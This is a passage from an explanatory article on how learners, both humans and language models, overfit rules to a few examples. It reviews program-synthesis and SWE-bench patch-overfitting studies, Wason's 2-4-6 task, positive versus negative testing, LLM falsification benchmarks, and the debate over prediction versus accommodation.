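With four examples, the conditional failure rate was thus about 66% for the first synthesiser and 32% for the second. The score of 0 out of 16 is less bad than it sounds, because the researchers ran each of those tasks 32 times, and a synthesiser that was right 95% of the time would have only a 19% chance of getting all 32 right.

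The second synthesiser also solved 36 of its 59 tasks from the examples supplied with the benchmark, 2 to 16 per task. Those tasks come from a program-synthesis competition called SyGuS. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 89 SyGuS string tasks and it solved 94.3% of them, but they followed the usual practice of counting a task as solved if the program fits all the examples. Their score measures how often GPT-4 finds a program that fits the examples, not how often such a program fails on a new string.

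### Altered arithmetic

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, gave models sums that follow a changed rule, such as adding 5 to every result. A model might see 123 + 10 = 138 and have to work out 20 + 4. The intended answer is 29. But multiplying the second number by 1.5 before adding also gives 138, and under that rule 20 + 4 is 26.

To find out how often wrong answers came from rules that fit every example, the researchers had Gemini 3.5 Flash turn each model's explanation into a program. They ran the program on all the examples and on the question. If it reproduced every example and the model's own answer, they counted the answer as valid under a different rule. Of 100 translations checked, 96 matched the model's explanation.

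With one example, counting such answers as correct raised GPT-5's accuracy by 59 percentage points. With 16 or more, it made almost no difference. The paper also reports what appears to be the share of wrong answers whose stated rule fitted every example, although it labels this column as a measure of finding the true rule. Combining that share with GPT-5's accuracy gives a rough estimate of how often a rule that fits every example fails on a new case, assuming every right answer came from such a rule.

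| Examples | Share of GPT-5's errors from fitting rules | Estimated conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.6% | 62% |
| 8 | 19.7% | 7% |
| 64 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

The first estimate is probably too low. In about a fifth of the questions, the changed rule gives the same answer as ordinary arithmetic, so a model can get them right without finding any rule.

With one example, 92.6% of GPT-5's errors came from rules that fit the example. The share was only 13.4% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, which usually failed to state a rule that fit the example. As with learners A and B, the better learner had the higher share.

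### Why the rates differ so much

| Task | Examples | What counts as a failure | Conditional failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, Wang and colleagues | usually 2–5 | wrong test grid | about 3% of puzzles |
| ARC, Li and colleagues | usually 2–5 | wrong test grid | about 9% of programs |
| List functions, Parab and colleagues | 0–10 | wrong on one held-out list | 11–24% of trials |
| Strings, *SynGuar* | 4 | any difference from the target | 32% or 66% of runs |
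| Altered arithmetic, O'Brien and colleagues | 1 | wrong answer to one question | about 62% of answers |
| Altered arithmetic, O'Brien and colleagues | 8 | wrong answer to one question | about 7% of answers |

Within single studies, adding examples sharply reduced the failure rate. Comparisons between studies are harder to interpret because the tasks, models and scoring also differed.

Grid examples can carry more information than arithmetic examples, which probably explains part of the gap between them. A typical ARC output can carry up to about 332 bits, while a three-digit answer carries about ten. This explanation is weaker for strings, because one of the examples in *SynGuar* eliminated about 73 bits' worth of programs and the synthesiser still overfitted.

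The breadth of the rule language doesn't predict failure rates on its own. Python can express far more rules than the string language in *SynGuar*, so many more wrong Python programs fit a few examples. But language models learn from code that people wrote, and they seldom propose the strangest of these programs. To extract the third word of a string, the first synthesiser in *SynGuar* produced a program that found the second run of capital letters, moved two characters along and took the next character. The program fitted both examples, but a programmer would be very unlikely to write it. The second synthesiser, which tries programs without conditions first, had about half the failure rate of the first, though it was tested on different tasks and input strings.

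The choice of examples may matter as well. People design ARC puzzles so that a solver can find the intended rule, whereas the strings and sums were random. This probably keeps the failure rate on ARC low, but the evidence from strings gives the idea little support. The second synthesiser solved only three more tasks with the benchmark's own examples than with four random ones, even though some tasks came with up to 16.

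The ARC failure rates also cover only puzzles for which the system found a program that fit every example, and these are mostly the easier ones. A better system would find fitting programs for harder puzzles too, so a larger share of its fitting programs could fail on new cases even as it solved more puzzles.

### Software that passes its tests

In software repair, tests serve as the shown cases. A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A *patch* is a change to the code, and *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) defines an *overfitting patch* as one that passes all available tests, including the one that revealed the bug, but is still incorrect. The problem is older than language models, and *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces the term to earlier research on automatic program repair.

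Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects. A system receives a project's code and a written description of a problem, and has to produce a patch. The benchmark then runs tests, hidden from the system, that the project's developers wrote for their own fix.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a patch that passes a visible test fails hidden tests. For each of 449 issues, a language model wrote a patch and, separately, a test based on the issue. If the patch failed the test, the model could revise either one up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the hidden tests, which the developers had written.

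| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed the visible test at once | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the developers' tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Patches that passed only after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the developers' tests | 14 (63.6%) | 13 (59.1%) |
| Failure rate for both groups together | 25.5% | 35.9% |

One issue concerned a web page that displayed the value {"foo": "bar"} with single quotation marks instead of double ones. The revised patch converted values to JSON, a standard text format for data, and showed a placeholder for an empty value whenever the conversion failed. It passed the visible test, which checked only {"foo": "bar"}. The developers' test included a value that JSON can't represent and required the page to show it in Python's own notation, but the patch showed the placeholder instead.

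Patches that needed revision failed about two to three times as often as those that passed on the first try. Revising a patch until it passes one particular test could well cause overfitting, as with GPT-4's exceptions for single lists. But the model had got these issues wrong at first, so they were probably harder. Revision doesn't always cause overfitting. In the ARC experiments by Wang and colleagues, three rounds of revision raised the number of solved puzzles from 24 to 30.

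A language model wrote the visible tests, so some of them may have been wrong. A patch that passes a wrong test resembles a rule that fits a corrupted example, and Ahmed and colleagues did not separate these cases from ordinary overfitting. When they let the models revise patches against the developers' tests for the issue, 5.8% of Claude's patches that passed those tests and 11.3% of GPT-4o's failed the remaining tests. The remaining tests checked only whether the patch had broken an existing feature, so these rates are not directly comparable with the others.

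The developers' tests can miss errors too. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches from 30 leading systems, all of which had passed SWE-bench's tests. They used a language model to write stricter tests in two stages. The model first wrote tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never ran. It then wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches (19.8%). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

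In one case, the code had to pass a database password to another program as text. The original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the step that converts other values to text, so they would fail if the password were a number.

Failures like that may be rare in practice, so the 19.8% is closer to the share of patches in which a thorough search finds a fault than to the chance that a patch fails on an ordinary input. An earlier tool, UTBoost, searched less thoroughly and lowered the top system's score by only one percentage point. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* cites an estimate in between, that overfitting patches inflate scores by 6.2 points on average. The stricter tests may also reject some correct patches, although Yu and colleagues tried to relax tests that depended on details of the developers' fix.

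### Hard-coded outputs

The extreme case is a program that hard-codes the expected outputs, like the faulty repair that returns 4 for 2 and 9 for 3. A patch for the JSON issue could do the same by displaying {"foo": "bar"} for every value. Such a program passes the filter, but its conditional failure rate on new cases would be close to 100%.

None of the rates above separates hard-coded programs from other failures, but one experiment by Ahmed and colleagues suggests that hard-coding was not the main cause of failure in their experiments. They repeated the revision step without showing the models the test, telling them only whether the patch had passed. The models could then copy an expected output only if the issue mentioned it. Across both models, 19 of the 30 patches that passed after this revision failed the developers' tests (63%), compared with 27 of 44 when the models could read the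 test (61%). The samples are small, but there is no sign that hiding the expected outputs helped.

Partial hard-coding is harder to recognise. "Delete the first 0 if there is one, otherwise the first 2" looks like a general rule. It gives the right output for any list whose third number is its first 0, so a held-out case of that kind would not expose it.

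## How people and language models test their own rules

A learner can test a candidate rule without held-out cases if it has access to an *oracle*, a person or program that gives the correct output for any input. The learner chooses a new input, uses the rule to predict the output, and compares the prediction with the oracle's answer. The choice of input matters because some inputs can't show that the rule is wrong.

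For a proposed rule that sorts items into members and non-members, a *positive test* is an item that fits the rule, and a *negative test* is an item that doesn't. If someone thinks the rule behind 2, 4, 6 is "numbers rising by two", then 6, 8, 10 is a positive test and 2, 4, 7 is a negative test.

### Wason's experiment

In the 1960 experiment, Wason tested 29 psychology undergraduates one at a time on the number triples task, with "increasing numbers" as the hidden rule. The students wrote down a reason for each triple they tried. Wason told them to announce the rule only when "highly confident". A student who announced a wrong rule could continue until they found the right one, gave up or reached 45 minutes.

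Only six of the 29 students were right at their first announcement. Another 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers rise by two, and one never announced a rule. Ten students were right at their second announcement, and 21 found the rule in the end.

The six students who were right first time had tried an average of 8.0 triples before announcing a rule, compared with 3.7 for the 22. A larger share of the six's triples also conflicted with reasons they had given. Wason compared each reason with the triple beside it and every later triple, and counted the incompatible and compatible ones. The average ratio of incompatible to compatible triples was 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Fifteen of the 22 tried no triples that were incompatible with their reasons.

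A student could score highly on this ratio without making any negative tests. One of the six tried nine triples, including 8, 10, 12 ("even numbers increasing in two's"), 6, 4, 2 ("even numbers decreasing in two's") and 1, 17, 23 ("ascending numbers"). Every triple fits the reason she wrote beside it. But under Wason's method her record has more than two mismatches for every match, because a triple like 1, 17, 23 also counts as a mismatch with all her earlier reasons. She may well have expected a "no" to 6, 4, 2, since her reason describes the triple and doesn't predict the answer. Even so, the ratio clearly depends on how readily someone moves on to new ideas, as well as on negative testing.

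Many students were slow to give up their ideas. For 18 of the 22, the reason for their first triple became at least part of the first rule they announced. More than half the time, students who heard that a rule was wrong chose a next triple that still fitted it. Three announced the same rule again in different words. Another student said that the numbers must ascend in regular steps and, when told this was wrong, immediately said that the third number must exceed the second by as much as the second exceeds the first. Wason compared such rewording to magical thinking, in which people believe a spell failed only because someone pronounced it badly.

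Most students in Wason's experiment stopped after a few triples that agreed with their first idea. This result is too narrow to support Wason's conclusion that very few intelligent young adults spontaneously test their beliefs when a problem doesn't look scientific. The students had some excuse, since an experimenter who offers 2, 4, 6 seems to be hinting at a narrow rule. Wason also considered whether number-series puzzles had taught them to expect only one rule to fit.

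### Which tests can refute which rules

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that positive tests failed Wason's students because the task used a target rule that contains all the rules that come to mind first. With other target rules, positive tests would have worked. The table shows the five possible relations between the candidate rule "numbers rising by two" and a target rule.

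| The candidate is | Example of a target | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes" |
| Too broad | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | No |
| Partly overlapping | Three even numbers | Yes: 1, 3, 5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4, 6, 2 gets a "yes" |
| Entirely separate | Decreasing numbers | Yes: every one gets a "no" | Yes: 6, 4, 2 gets a "yes" |
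| Identical | Numbers rising by two | No | No |

A positive test refutes the candidate rule only if it uses a case that the candidate accepts and the target rule rejects. When the candidate is too narrow, no such case exists. For example, if the candidate is "rises by two" and the target is "increasing", every triple that fits the candidate also fits the target, so the student gets a "yes" every time and grows more confident in a wrong rule.

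Positive tests also work when the candidate rule is too broad. If the candidate is "numbers that rise by two" and the target is "consecutive even numbers", the triple 1, 3, 5 fits the candidate but gets a "no", which refutes it. A student who made only negative tests would not discover the error. Any triple that doesn't rise by two also fails to be three consecutive even numbers, so the answer would always be "no", as the candidate predicts.

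Even when some negative tests can refute the candidate rule, many others won't. In Wason's task, the triple 6, 4, 2 breaks both the candidate, "rising by two", and the target, "increasing", so the answer is "no", as the candidate predicts. Only a triple that breaks the candidate but fits the target, such as 2, 4, 7, refutes the candidate.

A learner doesn't know which row of the table applies, although the fourth is impossible for a candidate that fits 2, 4, 6. Klayman and Ha therefore separate two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation". One is trying cases that the candidate rejects, and the other is trying the cases most likely to prove it wrong. Philosophers of science such as Karl Popper recommended the second. The two are equivalent in Wason's task but not in general.

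Positive testing also differs from *confirmation bias*, which Nickerson (1998) defines as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favor an existing belief. Someone who tries 1, 3, 5 may be honestly trying to disprove the rule.

### The case for positive tests

Klayman and Ha's defence of positive testing rests on a calculation. Suppose a disease affects 50 people in a population of 1,000, and a doctor's rule also picks out 50 people, 30 of whom have the disease. The rule then wrongly picks 20 healthy people and misses 20 ill people among the 950 it passes over. Examining someone the rule picks exposes a mistake 40% of the time (20 in 50), compared with about 2% of the time (20 in 950) for someone it passes over.

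More generally, let the target and the candidate each accept a share p of all cases, and let o be the share that both accept. The chance that a random positive test refutes the candidate is (p − o)/p, and the chance for a random negative test is (p − o)/(1 − p). The first is larger by a factor of

(1 − p)/p,

which is 19 in the medical example. Positive tests are the better choice whenever p is below one half, however good or bad the candidate is, as long as it is wrong.

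This advantage remains if the candidate rule accepts more cases than the target, as long as the candidate rule accepts no more than half of all cases. If it accepts fewer cases than the target, either kind of test may be better. The choice of test also depends on which mistakes are worse. Klayman and Ha give the example of a personnel director who worries more about hiring incompetent people than about missing good ones. The director should therefore check the applicants judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, missed cases are worse, so it makes sense to check people who tested negative.

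In practice, target rules often fit only a small share of cases, since most people don't have any given disease and most things aren't dogs. Even "increasing numbers", the target in Wason's task, accepts only about one triple in six. If a student's candidate rule accepted equally many triples, positive tests would be five times as likely as negative tests to expose a mistake. Positive tests work poorly in Wason's task because the usual candidate accepts far fewer triples than the target.

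A student can't see this mismatch from 2, 4, 6 alone, but could discover it by testing random triples. With whole numbers up to 100, about one random triple in six would get a "yes", but only about one in 10,000 would fit the candidate rule. Six random triples would include at least one "yes", and so refute the candidate, about two-thirds of the time.

Klayman and Ha calculated which test is more likely to refute a single candidate rule. In *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy*, Navarro and Perfors (2011) asked instead which test helps a learner find the right rule among many. If those rules are equally plausible, a learner who could keep them all in mind would test a case that fits half of them, and would have no reason to prefer positive tests.

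People can keep only a few rules in mind, however. Suppose 32 rules remain and each accepts a quarter of all cases. About eight of them will accept a random case, well short of the ideal 16. If the learner has four of the rules in mind and picks a case that all four accept, about a quarter of the other 28 will accept it too, so about 11 rules accept it in all. Only about seven accept a case that all four reject. The positive test therefore comes closer to an even split, even though the learner knows nothing about the other 28 rules. Joseph Austerweil, Thomas Griffiths and others have also defended positive testing on the assumption that rules accept a minority of cases.

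The benefit is small when the learner has only one rule in mind, as the totals are then 8.75 and 7.75. The calculation also assumes that the rules accept cases independently of one another. This is false for the rules that 2, 4, 6 suggests, because each is a special case of the next: "even numbers rising by two", "numbers rising by two", "numbers rising by equal steps" and "increasing numbers". The triple 8, 10, 12 satisfies all four, so asking about it eliminates none of them. The defence shows that positive testing can be a sensible general habit, but not that it is sensible for this set of rules.

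Navarro and Perfors also tried to explain why people usually think of narrow rules. They assumed that items in a good category resemble one another more than they resemble everything else. A small group can easily consist of unusually similar items, such as mother, father, daughter and son, while in a large group the similarities tend to average out. With ten items whose similarities are random, the variance of the score on this measure is about twice as large for a group of four as for a group of six, so small groups usually get the best scores. Narrow rules therefore seem natural, but people's first guesses may be too narrow when the correct rule is broad.

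How people test hypotheses can depend on the task. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students used a disconfirming strategy when they only had to assess hypotheses, and a different strategy when they also had to come up with them. This suggests that people don't have a fixed inability to look for counterexamples.

### Looking for two rules at once

In 1980, Ryan Tweney and colleagues changed only how the experimenter described the task. The experimenter called increasing triples "DAX" and all others "MED", answered with those labels instead of "yes" or "no", and asked participants to find both rules. According to Klayman and Ha, participants succeeded much more often, although they made even fewer negative tests than usual.

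The explanation is that participants made positive tests of two rules. A participant might think that DAX triples rise by two and MED triples rise by unequal steps. Trying 2, 4, 7 is then a positive test of the MED rule. If the answer is "DAX", the MED rule is wrong, and so is the DAX rule, which excluded 2, 4, 7. Since every triple is either DAX or MED, a positive test of one rule is also a negative test of the other.

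People therefore didn't have to overcome their preference for positive tests to try the triples they needed. The result also shows why counting negative tests can mislead, since whether a test is negative depends on which rule the participant has in mind.

### Language models on the number task

*Failing to Falsify* reports a larger version of the task for language models, with 80 games and 16 different target rules. Each game starts from a triple that fits four rules, any of which may be the target. For example, the triple 97, 67, 37 fits "all prime", "at least one prime", "all positive" and "in non-increasing order".

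The model states a rule, then tests up to 45 triples, one at a time. After each test, it is told whether the triple fits the target rule and states its current rule again. The game counts as a success if a second language model judges that any of the stated rules matches the target. This version is easier than Wason's in one way, because the model never has to decide whether it is confident enough to stop. But the model is also never told that a stated rule is wrong.

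To classify a test, the researchers turn the model's latest rule into a short program and run it on the triple. They then divide the number of negative tests by the number of positive ones, so a ratio of 0.25 means one negative test for every four positive tests. Because this method compares each triple only with the latest rule, the ratios are not comparable with Wason's 1.79 and 0.24.

The study counts eleven models, but there are eight, three of which ran both with and without reasoning.

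| Model | Success without reasoning | Negative tests per positive test | Success with reasoning | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 21% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 34% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 41% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | | |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | | | 35% | 0.32 |
| QwQ-32B | | | 50% | 0.36 |
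| Gemini 2.5 Pro | | | 73% | 0.66 |

All the models made more positive tests than negative ones. Testing never led GPT-4o to the right rule. In all nine games where it succeeded, its first guess, made before any test, was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first guess was also right in about 9% of games, but it found the rule after testing in most of the others.

Across models and prompts, more negative testing was associated with more success. But turning on reasoning in the three Qwen models raised their success rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, even though their ratio of negative to positive tests fell by more than half. Reasoning may have made the models better at finding rules that fit the answers they had already received.

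More negative testing isn't always better here, either, because the targets include narrow rules such as "all cube numbers" as well as broad ones such as "at least one odd". A model that guesses "at least one odd" when the target is "all cube numbers" needs a positive test to find out that its guess covers triples that don't fit the target, such as those with an odd number but no cubes.

### Word categories

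Bertolazzi and colleagues designed *FALSIFYBENCH* to prompt a first guess that is too narrow. They used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. The target is a broad category, such as "animal", and the three opening examples come from a narrower category inside it, such as "vertebrate". A player who sees three vertebrates will probably guess a rule narrower than "animal", and can discover the mistake only by testing something outside the guess, such as an insect.

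Twelve models each played 100 games of up to 20 turns, with five target categories: animals, artefacts, body parts, food and plants. On each turn, the player either tested three new items or guessed the category, and a wrong guess didn't end the game. The same model acted as the oracle, in separate sessions that included the target. The oracle classified each test as positive or negative according to what the player was trying to do.

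GPT-5.2-Chat won the most games, 75%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B with 68%. The best model without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1, won 41%. Reasoning wasn't enough for the smaller models, as GPT-5-Nano won only 12%. (Several companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher.)

Models that made a larger share of positive tests tended to win fewer games. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. Positive tests made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, but 66% to 82% for each model without extended reasoning.

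The pattern also appeared within single models. Positive tests made up 20% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests in the games it won and 50% in those it lost. Bertolazzi and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 1,200 games, allowing for differences between the language models. The fit implies that a typical language model with an accurate oracle would succeed in about 88% of games if it made only negative tests and in about 10% if it made only positive tests.

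Oracle mistakes don't seem to explain the failures. A person checked one test answer and one guess answer from each game where possible. Games with a mistake ended in success only slightly less often, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

These results make it very plausible that positive tests cause failure here, because the games are built so that the usual first guess is too narrow for positive tests to refute. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that, for almost every model, the current guess was too narrow on more than half of the test turns.

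The size of the effect is much less certain. Artefacts were by far the hardest category, with most models winning between 0% and 30% of those games, and they also prompted the most positive testing. The statistical model adjusts for which language model was playing but not for the category. Part of the correlation within each language model may therefore arise because harder games lead to both more positive tests and more failures.

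Skill at thinking of broader rules could also cause both negative tests and success. A player who sees three guitars and can think of "musical instrument" or "artefact" has an obvious reason to try a drum or a hammer. A player who can think only of "guitar" lacks that reason and is also unlikely to guess the target. Wason rightly argued that a learner can make a negative test without an alternative in mind, by changing an earlier triple so that it breaks the candidate rule. But having an alternative makes it easier to choose what to change.

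Some failures had little to do with the kind of test. The models held candidate rules that only partly overlapped the target more often in lost games than in won ones, by 27 percentage points for GPT-5.2-Chat, and positive tests can refute such rules. Players also proposed rules about spelling, such as every item starting with the letter "a". GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves in 92% of the games it lost. That figure is less striking because lost games last longer and so give more opportunities for such rules.

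A model that refutes its own candidate rules more often doesn't necessarily win more games. GPT-OSS-20B chose a test that refuted its candidate on 59.2% of test turns, more than any other model, but GPT-5.2-Chat won more games with a rate of 49.5%.

### Prompts that encourage negative tests

An experiment that changes how a model tests its rules can give better evidence of cause than a correlation. *Failing to Falsify* reran all 80 number games with two prompts adapted from psychology experiments.

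The *think-in-opposites* prompt comes from work by Erika Branchini and colleagues, who trained people on Wason's task. It tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple with the opposite feature. If the opening triple is 12, −36, −36, where the last two numbers are equal, the model might try a triple in which they differ. A "yes" suggests that the rule doesn't depend on that feature.

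The *dual-goal* prompt is the DAX and MED version. The model has to state a rule for each group, and the answer to each test is "DAX" or "MED".

| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Think in opposites | Dual goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without reasoning | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Both prompts raised the success rate and the share of negative tests in the six models with reasoning. The paper's headline rise from 42% to 56% is an average over the two prompts and covers only these models. In models without reasoning, the prompt to think in opposites helped a little, but the dual-goal prompt lowered success. With the dual goal, the success rate of Qwen3-32B without reasoning fell from 33% to 10%, and it succeeded only when its first guess was right. Keeping track of two rules may be too hard for a model that can't reason before it answers.

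Since the games were the same, the differences in success must come from the prompts or from chance, and the statistical tests make chance unlikely for the models with reasoning. The differences alone don't establish that the prompts worked by increasing negative tests, because the prompts changed other things too. The think-in-opposites prompt tells the model how to interpret an answer, and the dual-goal prompt requires it to describe the triples that don't fit. Both also led to longer reasoning in most cases. Qwen3-8B wrote an average of about 1,100 tokens per turn with the ordinary prompt, 1,700 with think-in-opposites and 2,100 with the dual goal.

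Changes in success didn't always match changes in negative testing. With think-in-opposites, QwQ-32B's success rose from 50% to 59%, but its ratio of negative to positive tests barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. GPT-4o's success rose from 11% to 16% while its ratio fell. With the dual goal, Llama 3.3 ran more negative tests but succeeded no more often.

### Training a model to test differently

The same researchers also fine-tuned models, which means training them further on a particular kind of example. The examples were 72,000 tests from games with other target rules, along with the reasoning that led to each test. The fine-tuned models then played with the ordinary prompt.

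| Tests used to train Qwen3-8B | Success | Negative tests per positive test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.15 |
| Its own, with think-in-opposites | 35% | 0.31 |
| Qwen3-32B's, with the ordinary prompt | 44% | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B's, with think-in-opposites | 59% | 0.38 |

The last two rows are some of the better evidence that the way of testing matters. In both, the larger model supplied the tests and only its prompt differed, but success was 15 points higher when the prompt encouraged opposites. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of negative tests, because Qwen3-8B also learned from the reasoning. Other things matter too, since copying the larger model's ordinary tests (third row) more than doubled success, although the small rise in the ratio could easily be due to chance.

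The researchers then tried the fine-tuned models on the *blicket test*, which psychologists designed to study how children infer causes. A device turns on depending on which objects are on it. The model has to identify the objects that matter and say whether the device needs at least one of them, all of them or exactly one. After training on number games, Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these problems, up from 57%. Using a think-in-opposites prompt on the blicket test itself worked better, raising the score to 86%. The 8B model improved only from 32% to 34% after the same kind of training.

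The pattern was reversed on competition mathematics. The models could retry each problem up to five times after a wrong answer was flagged. The fine-tuned 8B model solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2025, compared with 33% for the original. The 32B model improved less, and its improvement could be due to chance. Trying another solution after an error is somewhat like giving up a refuted rule. But the experiment did not include a comparison model trained on ordinary number games, so the improvement may not come from negative testing.

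### When the model already has the candidates

Thinking of the right rule and testing it are different skills, and another experiment in *Failing to Falsify* partly separates them. The researchers gave the three Qwen models, with reasoning on, a list of rules that fitted the opening triple and told them that all were equally likely. Each opening triple had 12 possible targets. The model could make four tests and state a rule five times.

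| Model | Success, ordinary prompt | Success, think in opposites | Negative tests per positive test, ordinary prompt | Negative tests per positive test, think in opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 69% | 78% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-14B | 79% | 79% | 0.87 | 1.91 |
| Qwen3-32B | 77% | 79% | 1.00 | 2.05 |

For the two larger models, the ratio of negative to positive tests about doubled, but success rose by two points at most. The researchers suggest that the task was too easy for better testing to make much difference. That may be part of the reason, although the models still failed in about a fifth of the games. Across models, prompts and opening triples, the researchers also report a correlation of only 0.34 between negative testing and success.

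When given the list, all three models succeeded far more often after four tests than they had after 45 tests without it. Chance explains some of this, since any five different rules from a list of 12 would include the target 42% of the time without testing. But the models did much better than that, and even with the ordinary prompt they made a far larger share of negative tests than without the list. Access to several rules apparently makes it easier for a model to choose a case that its current leading rule rejects.

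## Checking a rule with the examples already in hand

Someone who has typed three rows into a spreadsheet, or who is solving a puzzle with three pairs of grids, may have no way to get the correct output for a new input. They can still test a rule by setting one example aside, forming the rule from the others, and checking whether it gives the known output for this *held-out case*.

Suppose a learner has the cases 2 → 4, 3 → 9 and 4 → 16 and sets aside the third. If the first two suggest the rule 5x − 6, the learner rejects it because it gives 14 for 4 instead of 16. The rule x² gives 16 and passes. A rule based on all three cases from the start would also give 16 for 4, but so would a list of the three pairs.

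### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long debated whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it. In *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, Dellsén (2025) says that a hypothesis *accommodates* data if someone designed it to fit them, and *predicts* data if it fits them without having been designed to. By this definition, a theory can predict data that were already known. Philosophers often credit Einstein with predicting a peculiarity of Mercury's orbit that astronomers already knew about, because it seemingly played no part in the construction of his theory. Similarly, a case that the learner had all along can count as held out if it had no influence on the rule.

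The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher. One person watches 99 coin tosses with no apparent pattern, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another predicts all 100 tosses in advance, also ending with heads, and gets the first 99 right. Most people would trust the second person more about the last toss. The chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person probably has some method, while the first has only repeated known results and added a guess.

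Marc Lange altered the coin-toss example so that heads and tails alternate. Someone who has watched 99 such tosses and expects the pattern to continue seems about as trustworthy as someone who predicted them all. The advantage of prediction therefore depends on whether the rule could be an arbitrary list of outcomes.

Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, use overfitting to explain why predicting data can support a theory more than accommodating data does. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny bases her theory on part of the data and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie sees all of it before she proposes hers. If they propose the same theory, Penny's success gives no extra reason to believe it. The same is true if we can score both theories directly for fit and simplicity. But if we don't know what the theories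 are or how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she did not overfit.

On this view, accommodation is a poor method only when nothing guards against overfitting. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, repeat Hitchcock and Sober's example of a woman who measures her desk as 150 centimetres wide and concludes that its width is between 149 and 151 centimetres. Her hypothesis is reasonable even though she built it to fit her one measurement.

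John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that the special value of prediction is "altogether imaginary". People who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have some independent reason for it, and Keynes thought that this reason accounts for all of the apparent extra value. Bayes' rule partly supports Keynes, since a rule's final probability depends on its prior and on the cases, regardless of their order. But someone who gets a rule from a language model seldom knows a sensible prior for it, or how many other rules the model tried. Passing a held-out case is useful evidence because it doesn't require that knowledge.

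Hitchcock and Sober's scoring method is less useful for exact examples. It takes the logarithm of the probability that a model's best curve gives to the data, then subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. If the outputs contain no errors, every rule that fits gives them probability 1, whose logarithm is zero, so only the penalty for parameters remains. For 2 → 4 and 3 → 9, a straight line has two parameters and a general quadratic has three, so the method would favour the line, 5x − 6.

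Douglas and Magnus also describe a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, fits her theory to it, and then publicly "predicts" the same evidence. An automated system can do this without intent to deceive. If a rule fails on a held-out case and the system revises the rule and tests it on that case again, the case has become a shown case.

### What passing is worth

If a method returns only rules that fit the examples it was shown, the rule it returns will match those examples whether or not it is right elsewhere. On a held-out case, the target rule always passes, while a rule with error rate ε passes with probability 1 − ε. Each held-out case that a rule passes therefore doubles the odds that it is the target rule rather than one that is wrong half the time.

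A rule with error rate ε has a (1 − ε)^m chance of passing m independent cases. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

| Held-out cases passed, with no failures | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

The limit of 63% means that a rule with a higher error rate would pass all three cases less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean the error rate has a 95% chance of being below 63%, because that chance also depends on the prior.

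This is the earlier sample-size bound with only one rule in the rule space. The guarantee does not depend on how many rules the learner searched, as long as the learner chose one before the test.

With three examples, though, the guarantee isn't much use. Keeping one back leaves only two for forming the rule, and passing a single test rules out only error rates above 95%. A failure is more informative, because one wrong output is enough to reject the rule if the examples contain no errors.

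### Choosing the best of many rules

Suppose a model proposes 100 wrong rules, each of which fails on half of all cases, independently of the others. Each rule has a 1/8 chance of passing three held-out cases, so about twelve will pass. The chance that none will is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 630,000. Someone looking for a rule that passes will therefore almost certainly find one, even though all 100 are wrong.

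A learner needs eleven held-out cases to have less than a 5% chance that any of these rules passes. To be equally confident that the error rate is at most 5%, a learner who chooses among 100 rules needs 149 held-out cases instead of 59.

The same problem arises in science. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study that compared many early experiences, such as nursing and toilet training, with later traits, such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to appear by chance. The philosopher Deborah Mayo argues that hypotheses picked this way haven't passed a *severe test*, one that a false hypothesis would probably fail.

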